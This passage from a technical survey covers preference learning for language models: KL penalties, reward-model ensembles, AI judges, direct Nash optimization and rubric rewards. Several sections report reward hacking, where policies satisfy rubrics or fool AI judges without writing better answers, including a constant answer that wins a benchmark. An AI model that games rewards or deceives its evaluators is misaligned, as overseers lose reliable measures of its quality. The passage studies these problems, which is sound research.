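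Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy, which requires no training, is to ask the model for several answers together with their probabilities. Most of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers. Across 20 answers to each of a set of simple questions, GPT-4o reached 56% coverage with the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling* and 67% with the plain request.

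### Penalties, ensembles and pessimism

The KL penalty is the usual defense against overoptimization, but it measures distance from the reference policy, not the reliability of the scores. Suppose again that all answers are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a large supply of answers and β = 0.5, RLHF raises the average score by 2, entirely through error, at a KL divergence of 2.

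In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the initial policy, the true score was the same with or without it, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Gupta and colleagues found that their REINFORCE policy's summaries grew too long, even though it stayed closer to the reference policy than the two cautious policies did. A policy can therefore get much worse without moving far from the reference if it moves in the wrong direction.

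Developers try to measure reliability directly with ensembles. They train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the models disagree. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and another answer scores of 3, 0, 2, −1 and 2. The second answer has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0. If developers use each answer's lowest score instead, the first ranks higher, with 0.9 against −1.

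Taking the lowest plausible score is a form of pessimism. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) explains that pessimism reduces overestimates but increases underestimates. An excellent but unusual answer may lose because the models weren't trained on anything like it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) nevertheless found that training with a pessimistic reward model could work without a KL penalty, and that it reached good policies the penalty would have excluded. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism also helps best-of-n sampling, but in a setting it describes as unrealistically simple.

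Pessimism is harder to apply to pairwise preferences, as an example from Gupta and colleagues shows. Suppose people always prefer answer A to B, and nobody has compared either with C. The policy faces an opponent who may choose any answer and assume any preferences consistent with the data. If the policy always gives A, the opponent can play C and assume that C beats A, and if the policy always gives C, the opponent can play A and assume the reverse. Being cautious therefore means giving A and C half the time each, even though nothing is known about C. Gupta and colleagues instead limit the opponent to answers that the data cover well, and the policy then always gives A.

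P3O, a practical method, trains the policy to win more comparisons and the preference model to lower the policy's win rate. Training penalizes the preference model for departing from its original predictions on answers like those in the data, so it can more easily take away wins that depend on answers the data covers poorly. A related method, PRPO, does the same with a reward model.

On the Reddit summaries, P3O beat Nash-EMA in 66% of comparisons and DPO in 65%, and its summaries stayed about as long as those people had preferred. On the assistant task, it won only 33% of comparisons with Nash-EMA. Both experiments left out the extra term that keeps the opponent close to the data, because the reference policy already resembled the source of the data. The results are therefore weak evidence for the part of the theory that solves the three-answer problem.

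Reward model ensembles and pessimistic methods don't help when the data are plentiful and biased. If thousands of annotators prefer flattery, five reward models trained on their choices will all score it highly, and a pessimistic method that penalizes disagreement between the models will leave the score high.

### Fresh comparisons during training

Another defense is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that annotators see the kinds of answers it has started to give. If the policy starts adding irrelevant lists because the reward model scores them highly, annotators can prefer answers without them before the lists become more common. This works only if annotators recognize the fault, and those who missed a false statistic in the first round may miss it again.

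New comparisons of the current policy's answers can also leave large parts of the answer space unexplored. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves, with a three-answer example, that repeated rounds of Nash training do not guarantee efficient exploration. If a policy gives the best answer once in a million attempts, annotators will hardly ever see it, however many rounds there are.

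Formenti and colleagues' method, from October 2026, trains two policies to find comparisons worth sending to annotators. It measures disagreement as the variance in the predictions of five preference models trained on different prompts. If all five give an answer a 0.7 chance of winning, the variance is 0. If they give it 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the variance is 0.084, which is close to the highest value in their held-out data.

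The two policies take turns as in SLHF, but the follower tries to write an answer that makes the five models disagree as much as possible, and the leader learns to give answers that make this difficult. Letting the leader adapt seems to keep the follower's answers more sensible. A follower trained against a changing leader met every requirement in 35% of IFEval prompts, compared with 28% for one trained against a fixed leader.

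Disagreement among the models was a moderately good guide to errors. Their average prediction matched the label on 92.0% of the tenth of held-out pairs with the least disagreement and 59.4% of the tenth with the most. The closeness of the average prediction to 1/2 was a slightly better guide, but a follower could maximize that closeness by copying the leader's answer, since identical answers always tie.

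After training, 33.7% of the two policies' pairs exceeded a threshold that 10% of the untrained policies' pairs had reached. The researchers checked 1,600 pairs from each source against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the AI judge that had labeled the training data. They found that 9.6% of the trained policies' pairs and 4.4% of the untrained policies' pairs both exceeded the threshold and contradicted the judge.

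That gain is per generated pair, but labeling is usually the main expense. Of the trained policies' pairs above the threshold, 29.7% contradicted the judge, compared with 34.3% of all the untrained policies' pairs. An annotator who labeled random pairs from the untrained policies would therefore have found errors slightly more often. Some of those errors may be near-ties, where a reversal matters little, and the trained policies' pairs may include errors that random sampling misses. The experiment did not test whether correcting the errors makes the preference models harder to exploit.

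The models can also agree and be wrong. All five started from the same small language model and learned from the same judge, so they may share the judge's mistakes, and checking their predictions against the judge's labels won't reveal those. Even with the judge's labels taken as correct, the five models' average prediction was wrong on 8% of the pairs where they disagreed least, and about half of the errors in the trained policies' pairs fell below the threshold. Human annotators could catch some of the judge's mistakes, but if pairs are chosen for review by disagreement, annotators will rarely see the ones where all five models repeat the judge's mistake.

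## AI judges in place of human comparisons

Several of the methods described so far, including Formenti and colleagues' search for errors, take their comparisons from an AI judge because people can't label new answers fast enough to keep up with training. These methods still have to convert the judge's verdicts into probabilities and then rewards, and the verdicts are useful only to the extent that they match what people prefer.

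### From a prompt to a probability

A judge's prompt usually contains the user's request, the two answers, the criteria and the permitted replies. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) uses Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to judge which of two continuations of a web text is better written. The prompt allows the replies A, B and C, where C means "about equally good". The researchers cut both continuations to the same length so that neither can win by being longer.

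The order of the answers affects the verdict, so developers usually ask twice and swap the answers. Let q(y, y') be the probability that the judge picks y when y comes first and y' second. The estimate of the preference function is then

p(y ≻ y' | x) = ½ · [q(y, y') + 1 − q(y', y)].

If the judge picks y with probability 0.8 when y comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, averaging the two gives an estimate of 0.6. Averaging cancels a bias that adds the same amount to whichever answer comes first, but not a bias toward long answers, because the same answer is longer in both orders.

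With one verdict per order, the estimate can only be 1, 1/2 or 0. Phi-4 replied C in 0.3% of calls, yet 22.8% of its comparisons ended in a tie because its verdicts in the two orders conflicted. It picked the first continuation 58.1% of the time, which implies that in about six out of seven conflicts it picked whichever text came first. Such a tie may mean the texts are close in quality, but it is not evidence that people would split evenly.

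Some models produce probabilities even when they can't do the task. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) therefore first checks whether a model can distinguish a story from a damaged copy of it. In a pilot, the check worked with a prompt for the "better" response but failed with a prompt for the more "creative" one.

### A training reward from pairwise verdicts

In May 2026, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, proposed a way to train directly on such verdicts. Each update has five steps:

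1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the method pairs them at random.
2. The judge compares each pair in both orders and must pick a winner each time. If the verdicts conflict, the method drops both answers.
3. A losing answer gets a reward of −γ. A winning answer gets γ multiplied by the length of the group's shortest winner and divided by its own length.
4. Answers whose meaning is far from the average of their subgroup get an extra reward for diversity.
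5. The method subtracts the average reward, divides by the standard deviation, and raises or lowers each answer's probability accordingly.

Suppose γ is 1, there is no diversity reward, and the winners of two pairs have 100 and 200 words. The winners get 1 and 0.5, and each loser gets −1. After the last step, these become 1.26, 0.70 and −0.98.

Apart from the length adjustment and the dropped ties, an answer's expected reward depends on its chance of beating another answer from the same policy. NLHF uses the same kind of reward when a policy trains against itself. But here a slight preference counts as much as a strong one if the judge picks the same answer whichever comes first.

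Cao and colleagues tested the method on role-playing, in which the model answers as a given character. The table shows their automatic scores for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The baseline used GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and scored each answer separately. The last column gives the number of answer groups with distinct meanings.

| Training | Character's style | Character's knowledge | General answer quality | Distinct meanings |
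|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 4.20 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| GRPO | 4.88 | 4.79 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| Pairwise reward only | 4.97 | 4.90 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Pairwise and diversity rewards | 4.99 | 4.93 | 2.60 | 2.27 |

The pairwise reward by itself beat GRPO on all three quality measures. Adding the diversity reward made the answers more varied but lowered their general quality, and every trained version was less varied than the original model. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged higher on role-playing, 4.15 against 4.05. Cao and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work, so the results don't show that people would prefer the new answers.

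### Two tests on creative writing

Two benchmarks give different impressions of how well AI judges and reward models predict people's preferences in creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, which first appeared in October 2025. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts.

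| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Answers from 20 language models, in English and Chinese | Stories by Reddit users, in English |
| Preferred text | Higher creativity score from trained annotators | More upvotes |
| Test pairs | 1,800 | 2,480 |
| Untrained judges, average | 53.9% | 66.9% |
| Best untrained judge | 68.7% (English) | 73% |
| Reward models | 52.7% for standard models | 78% for models trained on the forum |

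Automatic screening for WritingPreferenceBench removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favored the same answer, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. Standard reward models did little better than chance on these pairs. Ying and colleagues conclude that such models have mostly learned to detect errors, since they reach 95% on a benchmark of more objective tasks.

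The average of 52.7% covers only four models, one of them built for mathematics. Two of the four have identical scores in seven of the eight English genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving out one of those two raises the average only to 53.5%. The reported differences between genres are less reliable. One model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, but nearly all the poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the 18.2% is probably two correct answers out of 11.

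Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better. The three models of this kind averaged about 65% over both languages. On the English pairs, the best of them scored 81.8%, but another of the same size scored 56.8%. General-purpose models that reason before answering had no consistent advantage, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the best result.

For LitBench, Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which each story had at least 10 upvotes and the two counts clearly differed. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it couldn't win just by having more time to collect votes. They then removed pairs until longer stories no longer won more often. These steps mattered, since a small reward model trained on far more pairs without the time rule reached only about 65% accuracy on the same test. Reward models that output the winner directly reached 78%, while those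 that first wrote out their reasoning reached 72%.

Much of the gap between the benchmarks comes from the tests rather than the choice of models. DeepSeek-R1, an untrained judge in both, scored 71% on LitBench and 49% on the English part of WritingPreferenceBench. LitBench's upvotes combine the reactions of many readers, although they also reflect social motives and the tastes of Reddit's users. A vote count is a definite target, and Fein and colleagues asked the judge to predict it in some of the prompts they tried. The judges in WritingPreferenceBench had to decide how to weigh creativity, style and emotional effect.

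The filters probably explain less. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that grammatical errors and incoherence were not typical of the losing stories, so LitBench tests more than error detection.

The texts probably matter more, because stories by different people are likely to vary more than answers from language models. When Fein and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best and worst of 64 AI-written stories per prompt, crowdworkers chose the story ranked best 57% of the time and the one ranked worst 41%. The reward model's 78% therefore depends partly on testing it on the kind of stories it was trained on. The standard reward models in WritingPreferenceBench had no comparable training on the choices of that benchmark's annotators.

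Perfect agreement isn't possible on either benchmark. Requiring two of three annotators to agree excludes only pairs with ties, because at least two will always agree if each has to favor one of two answers. A second panel would probably reverse some of the labels.

Judges may also prefer AI writing to human writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports ratings of 100 human stories and 100 AI stories. People gave the two groups similar average scores for creativity, 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. An open-weight judge gave the human stories 4.90 on average and every AI story a 5. Used as a training reward, the judge's scores could not distinguish one AI story from another. The study used only one judge, and the two sets of stories were written for different prompts.

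### Newer judges and longer texts

Chen, Dong and colleagues released LongJudgeBench in June 2026 (*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*), covering research reports, surveys, medical reviews and other texts that average 9,250 tokens. Mean accuracy across all combinations of judge and supporting material was 56%, and the best combination reached 67%. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. A 12,000-token answer barely addressed the orientation, but the judge gave it 9.26, compared with a human score of 5.87.

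The creative writing part uses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The table shows how often six judges agreed with the annotators and how often swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict. If there were no ties, the last column can be calculated from the other two, because a reversed pair gives one correct verdict and one wrong one.

| Judge | Accuracy over both orders | Verdicts that reversed | Implied accuracy on the other pairs |
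|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

The most consistent judge was not the most accurate. Dropping conflicting verdicts, as Cao and colleagues do, would help DeepSeek-V4-Flash considerably but leave only about 100 pairs. It would hardly help Kimi-K2.6, which was usually consistent even when it disagreed with the annotators.

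Results from autumn 2026 are no more encouraging, but they come from older open models. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested 144 combinations of judge, prompt and criterion on replies to hate speech. When both replies answered the same post, the highest agreement with people was a kappa of 0.245 for coherence and 0.035 for suitability, where 0 means chance agreement. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

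### Direct Nash optimization

Direct Nash optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims at the same solution as NLHF. In theory, an answer's reward is its average probability of beating the current policy's answers, but the practical version uses AI ratings instead. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, November 2026) presents an independent re-implementation, but its runs date from the second half of 2024 and use models from that time.

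They trained for three rounds, each with about 21,000 new prompts:

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o writes a sixth.
2. GPT-4o rates all six together on a scale from 0 to 6.
3. Each answer with a rating of at least 5 becomes the winner in a pair with every answer rated at least two points lower. A one-point lead is enough if the policy's answer beats GPT-4o's.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs and on some pairs from earlier rounds, with the policy from the start of the round as the reference.

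The ratings put the six answers in a single order, so the pairs from one prompt can never form a cycle. The study therefore provides little evidence about the main theoretical advantage of Nash methods, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test cyclic preferences.

The next table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0. In the runs with open-weight raters, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2 replaced GPT-4o in the second step.

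| Starting model | Before training | GPT-4o as rater | Open-weight rater | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 45.3% | 40.1% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 16.3% | 82% |

These results suggest that the rating step doesn't need a proprietary model. But each figure comes from a single run, and the share of the gain kept depends on the opponent. Against an older version of GPT-4, the Llama model kept only 45% of its gain, while the Mistral model did about as well with either rater. Tsai and colleagues also have no record of which model wrote the sixth answer in the open-weight runs, which matters because leaving that answer out of a separate GPT-4o run lowered the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%.

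GPT-4o was also the AlpacaEval judge in every run, so the same model wrote training answers, rated them and evaluated the result. Some of the measured gain may come from the policies learning to write like GPT-4o. Answers also grew longer, from an average of 1,375 characters to 7,506 for the Mistral model with GPT-4o as rater. No people evaluated the answers.

### Related judges and a constant answer

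Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much an AI judge favors models trained on the output of a model related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged comparisons between the students. The leakage score is the amount by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under two teachers, as a percentage of that average. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers of a Mistral student, the score was 23.6%. A score of about this size would result if each teacher preferred its own student in 62% of comparisons and the other student in 38%.

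The effect was not universal, and the score was close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama as the teachers. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' series, and it was 2.8% when they were from older series by the same companies. It was 5.2% when students learned through DPO from the teachers' verdicts instead of imitating their answers. DNO as Tsai and colleagues ran it falls between imitating answers and learning from verdicts, because GPT-4o supplied both ratings and answers. In each round, GPT-4o's answer was the winner in 23% to 67% of the new pairs.

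The teachers recognized their students' answers at about chance level. A small classifier, however, could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had picked up distinctive habits. Rewriting answers to remove their style reduced one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was generally stronger on subjective tasks such as writing than on mathematics, which makes it a particular problem for open-ended prompts.

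Choosing an unrelated judge would not protect against every weakness. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a program that returns the same irrelevant text to every request and wins 86.5% of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons after the correction for length. A very high win rate is therefore possible without any useful content. The researchers designed the text to deceive the judge, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training finds such answers.

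### Cost, consistency and hidden disagreement

The practical case for AI judges is strong. In each round of the DNO runs, GPT-4o rated about 128,000 answers in five to six hours of computing time. Expert annotation of 640 research reports for LongJudgeBench cost about $2,260, or $3.50 per report. An AI judge can also apply the same instructions to every pair and evaluate new answers as soon as a policy starts producing them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that strong judges have agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat.

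People still have to set the standard that AI judges apply. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, compared a majority vote of eight untrained judges with one small judge trained on people's choices. The trained judge did better by 2.7 and 5.3 points on the two reported measures.

An AI judge's consistency can be misleading without evidence that it agrees with people. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), an AI judge gave the same verdict whichever story came first for 76.7% of pairs when it assessed instruction following, and for 83.3% when it assessed creative quality. But it agreed with human reviewers less often on creative quality (40.0%) than on instruction following (63.3%). The comparison covered only 30 pairs, with one reviewer each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

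An AI judge that always picks the majority's choice can hide disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A judge that picks A 60% of the time matches the population's split, but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Accuracy tests with one label per pair therefore favor the first judge, which hides the minority's preference. A reward model fitted to the second judge's verdicts would score A higher than B by log 1.5, or about 0.41, but with the first judge's verdicts, the gap would keep growing for as long as training continued.

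Asking the judge for a probability and measuring its squared error would correct this. In the example, a prediction of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24 and a prediction of 1 has 0.40, so the honest estimate scores better. Comparing a judge's probability with the vote share for an individual pair requires many human votes on that pair. Infinity-Chat has 25 votes per pair, and AI judges' scores matched its human ratings less well where annotators disagreed.

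## Written criteria: rubrics and principles

An AI judge that is asked only which answer is better has to use its own standard, but a developer can state one instead. Given a written criterion c, the preference function p(y ≻ y' | x) becomes p(y ≻ y' | x, c), the probability that the judge prefers y to y' when applying c. Context-aware preference models also add text to the input, but that text can describe the user's situation, whereas c describes what makes an answer good.

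*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences about a specific criterion can be far more objective than general ones. For the criterion "maximize output length", a program can compare two answers by counting their characters. Deciding which answer better avoids helping with a crime takes some interpretation, but less than deciding which is "safer".

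Stating the criterion can also separate preferences that an ordinary comparison mixes together. For the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", most people might choose "Time is a river" as clearer and "Time is a tailor, forever altering a coat you are still wearing" as more original, but split almost evenly if asked only which is better.

### From a rubric to a reward

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that evaluators can check independently and reproducibly. Analytic rubrics score several dimensions, such as style and accuracy, while atomic rubrics consist of yes-or-no questions.

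To turn an atomic rubric into a reward, a developer or a language model writes the criteria and gives each a weight. An AI judge then checks the answer against each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a common formula:

R(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · s_k(x, y) / Σ_k w_k,

where s_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the weight. The table applies two invented rubrics to the metaphors. They have the same criteria but different weights.

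| Criterion | River | Tailor | Weight for a classroom poster | Weight for a poetry magazine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-year-old would understand it at once | Yes | No | 5 | 1 |
| The comparison is unusual | No | Yes | 1 | 6 |
| It is one sentence long | Yes | Yes | 2 | 3 |

For the poster, the river scores 7/8 ≈ 0.88 and the tailor 3/8 ≈ 0.38. For the magazine, the river scores 0.4 and the tailor 0.9. The user mentioned neither a poster nor a magazine, so whoever sets the weights decides a question the prompt left open. The rubric also gives each answer a single score, so, like a Bradley-Terry model, it can't represent a preference cycle.

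Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. Suppose a rubric has one requirement worth 5 and one fault worth −5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divides the weighted sum by the total positive weight and sets negative results to 0. An empty answer scores 0, and so does an answer that has the fault and misses the requirement. Another common formula gives credit for avoiding faults, so the empty answer scores 0.5 and the faulty one scores 0.

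Weighted sums also let an answer make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose and 1 point each for six simpler features, such as a heading and a polite opening. An answer with the wrong dose and all six features scores 6/11, while one with the correct dose and none of them scores 5/11.

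In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prevent this by marking some criteria as essential. An answer that fails an essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, gets a reward of 0 regardless of its other strengths. They also use a program to check any value that can be compared with a known target, such as a time or a position in an image. On questions about images, their full method raised average scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on checkable final answers alone. Most open-ended prompts have fewer such targets, and people may disagree about which criteria are essential. Of the metaphors, the tailor would be ruled out if clarity were essential, and the river if originality were.

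### Adding criteria one at a time

A policy can learn to satisfy a fixed rubric without writing better answers. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write stories with a fixed rubric and saw the training reward climb almost to its maximum, while the win rate against the original model showed no consistent improvement. Their alternative combines pairwise comparisons with a rubric that grows during training:

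1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of answers on one criterion at a time, such as whether the story has a clear plot structure.
3. An answer's reward on that criterion is the share of the other seven answers it beats, which is its Borda count within the group.
4. The method averages these rewards over the criteria introduced so far. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.
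5. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
6. After every 100 training steps, the method adds another criterion.

When the fifth criterion is added, it gets a weight of 1/2 and each of the first four gets 1/8. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so a full list of 13 criteria requires at least 364 comparisons per prompt.

The method assumes that judging a story is easier than writing one. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having the original model choose the best of several of its own stories. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and its preference grew with the number of stories to choose from. The 100-step schedule comes from another test, in which they trained each model on a single criterion. The models kept improving on their criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

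GPT-5.2 preferred the model trained with the growing rubric to the original in 73.9% of comparisons on FictionBench, a creative writing benchmark. Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs of stories, preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons. If each had independently chosen the trained model 70.5% of the time, they would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were responding to shared features of the stories.

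The method raised the score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, by 14.6% over the original model. A language model grades the answers against criteria written by physicians. The researchers derived their 13 training criteria from the benchmark's rubrics, so some of the gain may come from training on the qualities the benchmark scores. Human evaluators judged only the stories, and they compared the trained model with the original, not with one trained on a fixed rubric.

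Automatic scores give some idea of what each part of the method contributes:

| Training | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, each answer scored separately | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | — |
| Growing rubric, each answer scored separately | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing rubric, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparing answers in pairs produced most of the gain for stories but little for health questions, where most of the gain came from adding criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because health criteria are easier to check. A judge can tell whether a single answer lists a treatment's side effects, but "clear plot structure" is easier to assess by comparing two stories. Comparisons are therefore still needed alongside written criteria when quality is subjective.

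The evidence for the growing rubric is weaker in creative writing. On FictionBench, win rates ranged from 73.9% to 81.0% across three random orders of the criteria. That range is wider than the gap between the growing and fixed rubrics when both use comparisons, though all three orders beat the fixed rubric. On another writing benchmark, the fixed rubric with comparisons scored higher than the growing one (82.0 versus 80.9). Adding a KL penalty to the full method cut its FictionBench win rate to 50.5%, so a penalty meant to limit overoptimization can also remove nearly all of the improvement.

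### Rubrics inferred from comparisons

Developers can ask a language model to infer a rubric from people's choices instead of writing one by hand. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for generated and edited images. For each labeled pair, a model sees which image people preferred and writes five candidate rubrics that explain why. In a separate step, a model judges the pair using each rubric. If its verdict doesn't match the original preference, a model revises the rubric, and the method discards the rubric after too many failed attempts. A model then merges the remaining rubrics into one.

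Three AI judges agreed with people's choices 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points more often across four benchmarks when their prompts included the merged rubric. GPT-5's agreement, for example, rose from 72.4% to 76.1% on a large collection of human judgments of images. A judge's choices can also serve as a training reward, with a fixed bonus for the winner and a fixed penalty for the loser.

Checking criteria against the original labels carries any bias in the sample into the rubric. Suppose a company that builds a homework tutor asks only teachers to compare answers, and they prefer formal notation. A criterion that favors formal notation passes because it predicts their choices, while one that favors plain language fails, even if most students would agree with it. The bias is still easier to find and remove in a rubric than in a reward model, because someone can read the rubric and delete the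 line about notation.

Random labels can also pass this check. Suppose an annotator picked the winner by tossing a coin, and each of five candidate rubrics independently has an even chance of reproducing that choice. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 1/2⁵ ≈ 97%, before any revisions. The model is also shown the winner before it writes each rubric, so it can produce a plausible reason for a random choice.

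Checking criteria on other pairs is a stricter test. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) had a model propose principles from about 20 comparisons, tested them on held-out pairs and combined the best into a standing instruction for a language model. To see whether the principles captured people's preferences, they had an AI judge count how many principles each answer satisfied and predict that the answer with more would win. This raised accuracy from 45.0% to 66.7% on pairs of secure and insecure code, but lowered it from 74.0% to 69.0% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

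The method did poorly on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, where requests cover many subjects. Krishnan and colleagues report a score of 0.55 for the written principles, barely above chance, and 0.70 for DPO. They conclude that preferences across such varied tasks may not reduce to a short set of rules. The choice of judge also made a large difference. In direct comparisons on the same dataset with the same settings, the written principles beat DPO 29% of the time with one AI judge and 58% with another.

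### Satisfying the rubric without improving

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements of rubric exploitation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs the reward came from GPT-4o-mini, an AI judge that often misapplied the criteria, and in others from the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no part in training.

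At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, such as naming one side effect when the criterion required two. They credited claims that an answer only implied. They also accepted statements that were on the right topic but didn't match the criterion. The stronger judge made about one seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

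Using a stronger judge only partly solved the problem. After medical training with that judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

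Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics mostly reward adding things. In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to content or features an answer should include, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. During training, answers met more of the first kind of criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%). A rubric's author can list the facts an answer needs, but there are too many ways to be misleading or irrelevant to list them all.

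The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric. Also, AI judges rather than people concluded that the answers got worse. AI judges often favor long answers, but these preferred the shorter ones, so that bias can't explain the result.

Without consulting a panel, developers can look for a sign that training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In runs with the weaker judge, the gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising until near the end.

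Other defenses change the rubric. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Rubric Dropout leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the policy's target keeps changing, while RubricArmor repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. When Motwani and colleagues randomly dropped criteria from their fixed rubric, the FictionBench win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7%. Dropping criteria makes the existing ones harder to exploit, but it can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

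### Constitutions and model specifications

A rubric usually covers one prompt or one kind of task, while constitutions and model specifications set out principles for a model's behavior in general. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model compares answers by such principles. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model draws one principle for each comparison. The criterion c therefore changes between comparisons, and a principle drawn more often has more influence, much like a criterion with a larger weight.

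OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as an evolving document. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and that Microsoft followed with a code of conduct in September. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience that Claude does not always follow the constitution.

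A model meant to follow every principle still needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. Buyl and colleagues studied this problem with 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. For each principle, GPT-4o judged whether one of two answers fit it better or neither did. A pair of answers shows consensus if at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other, conflict if two principles favor different answers, and indifference if no principle favors either.

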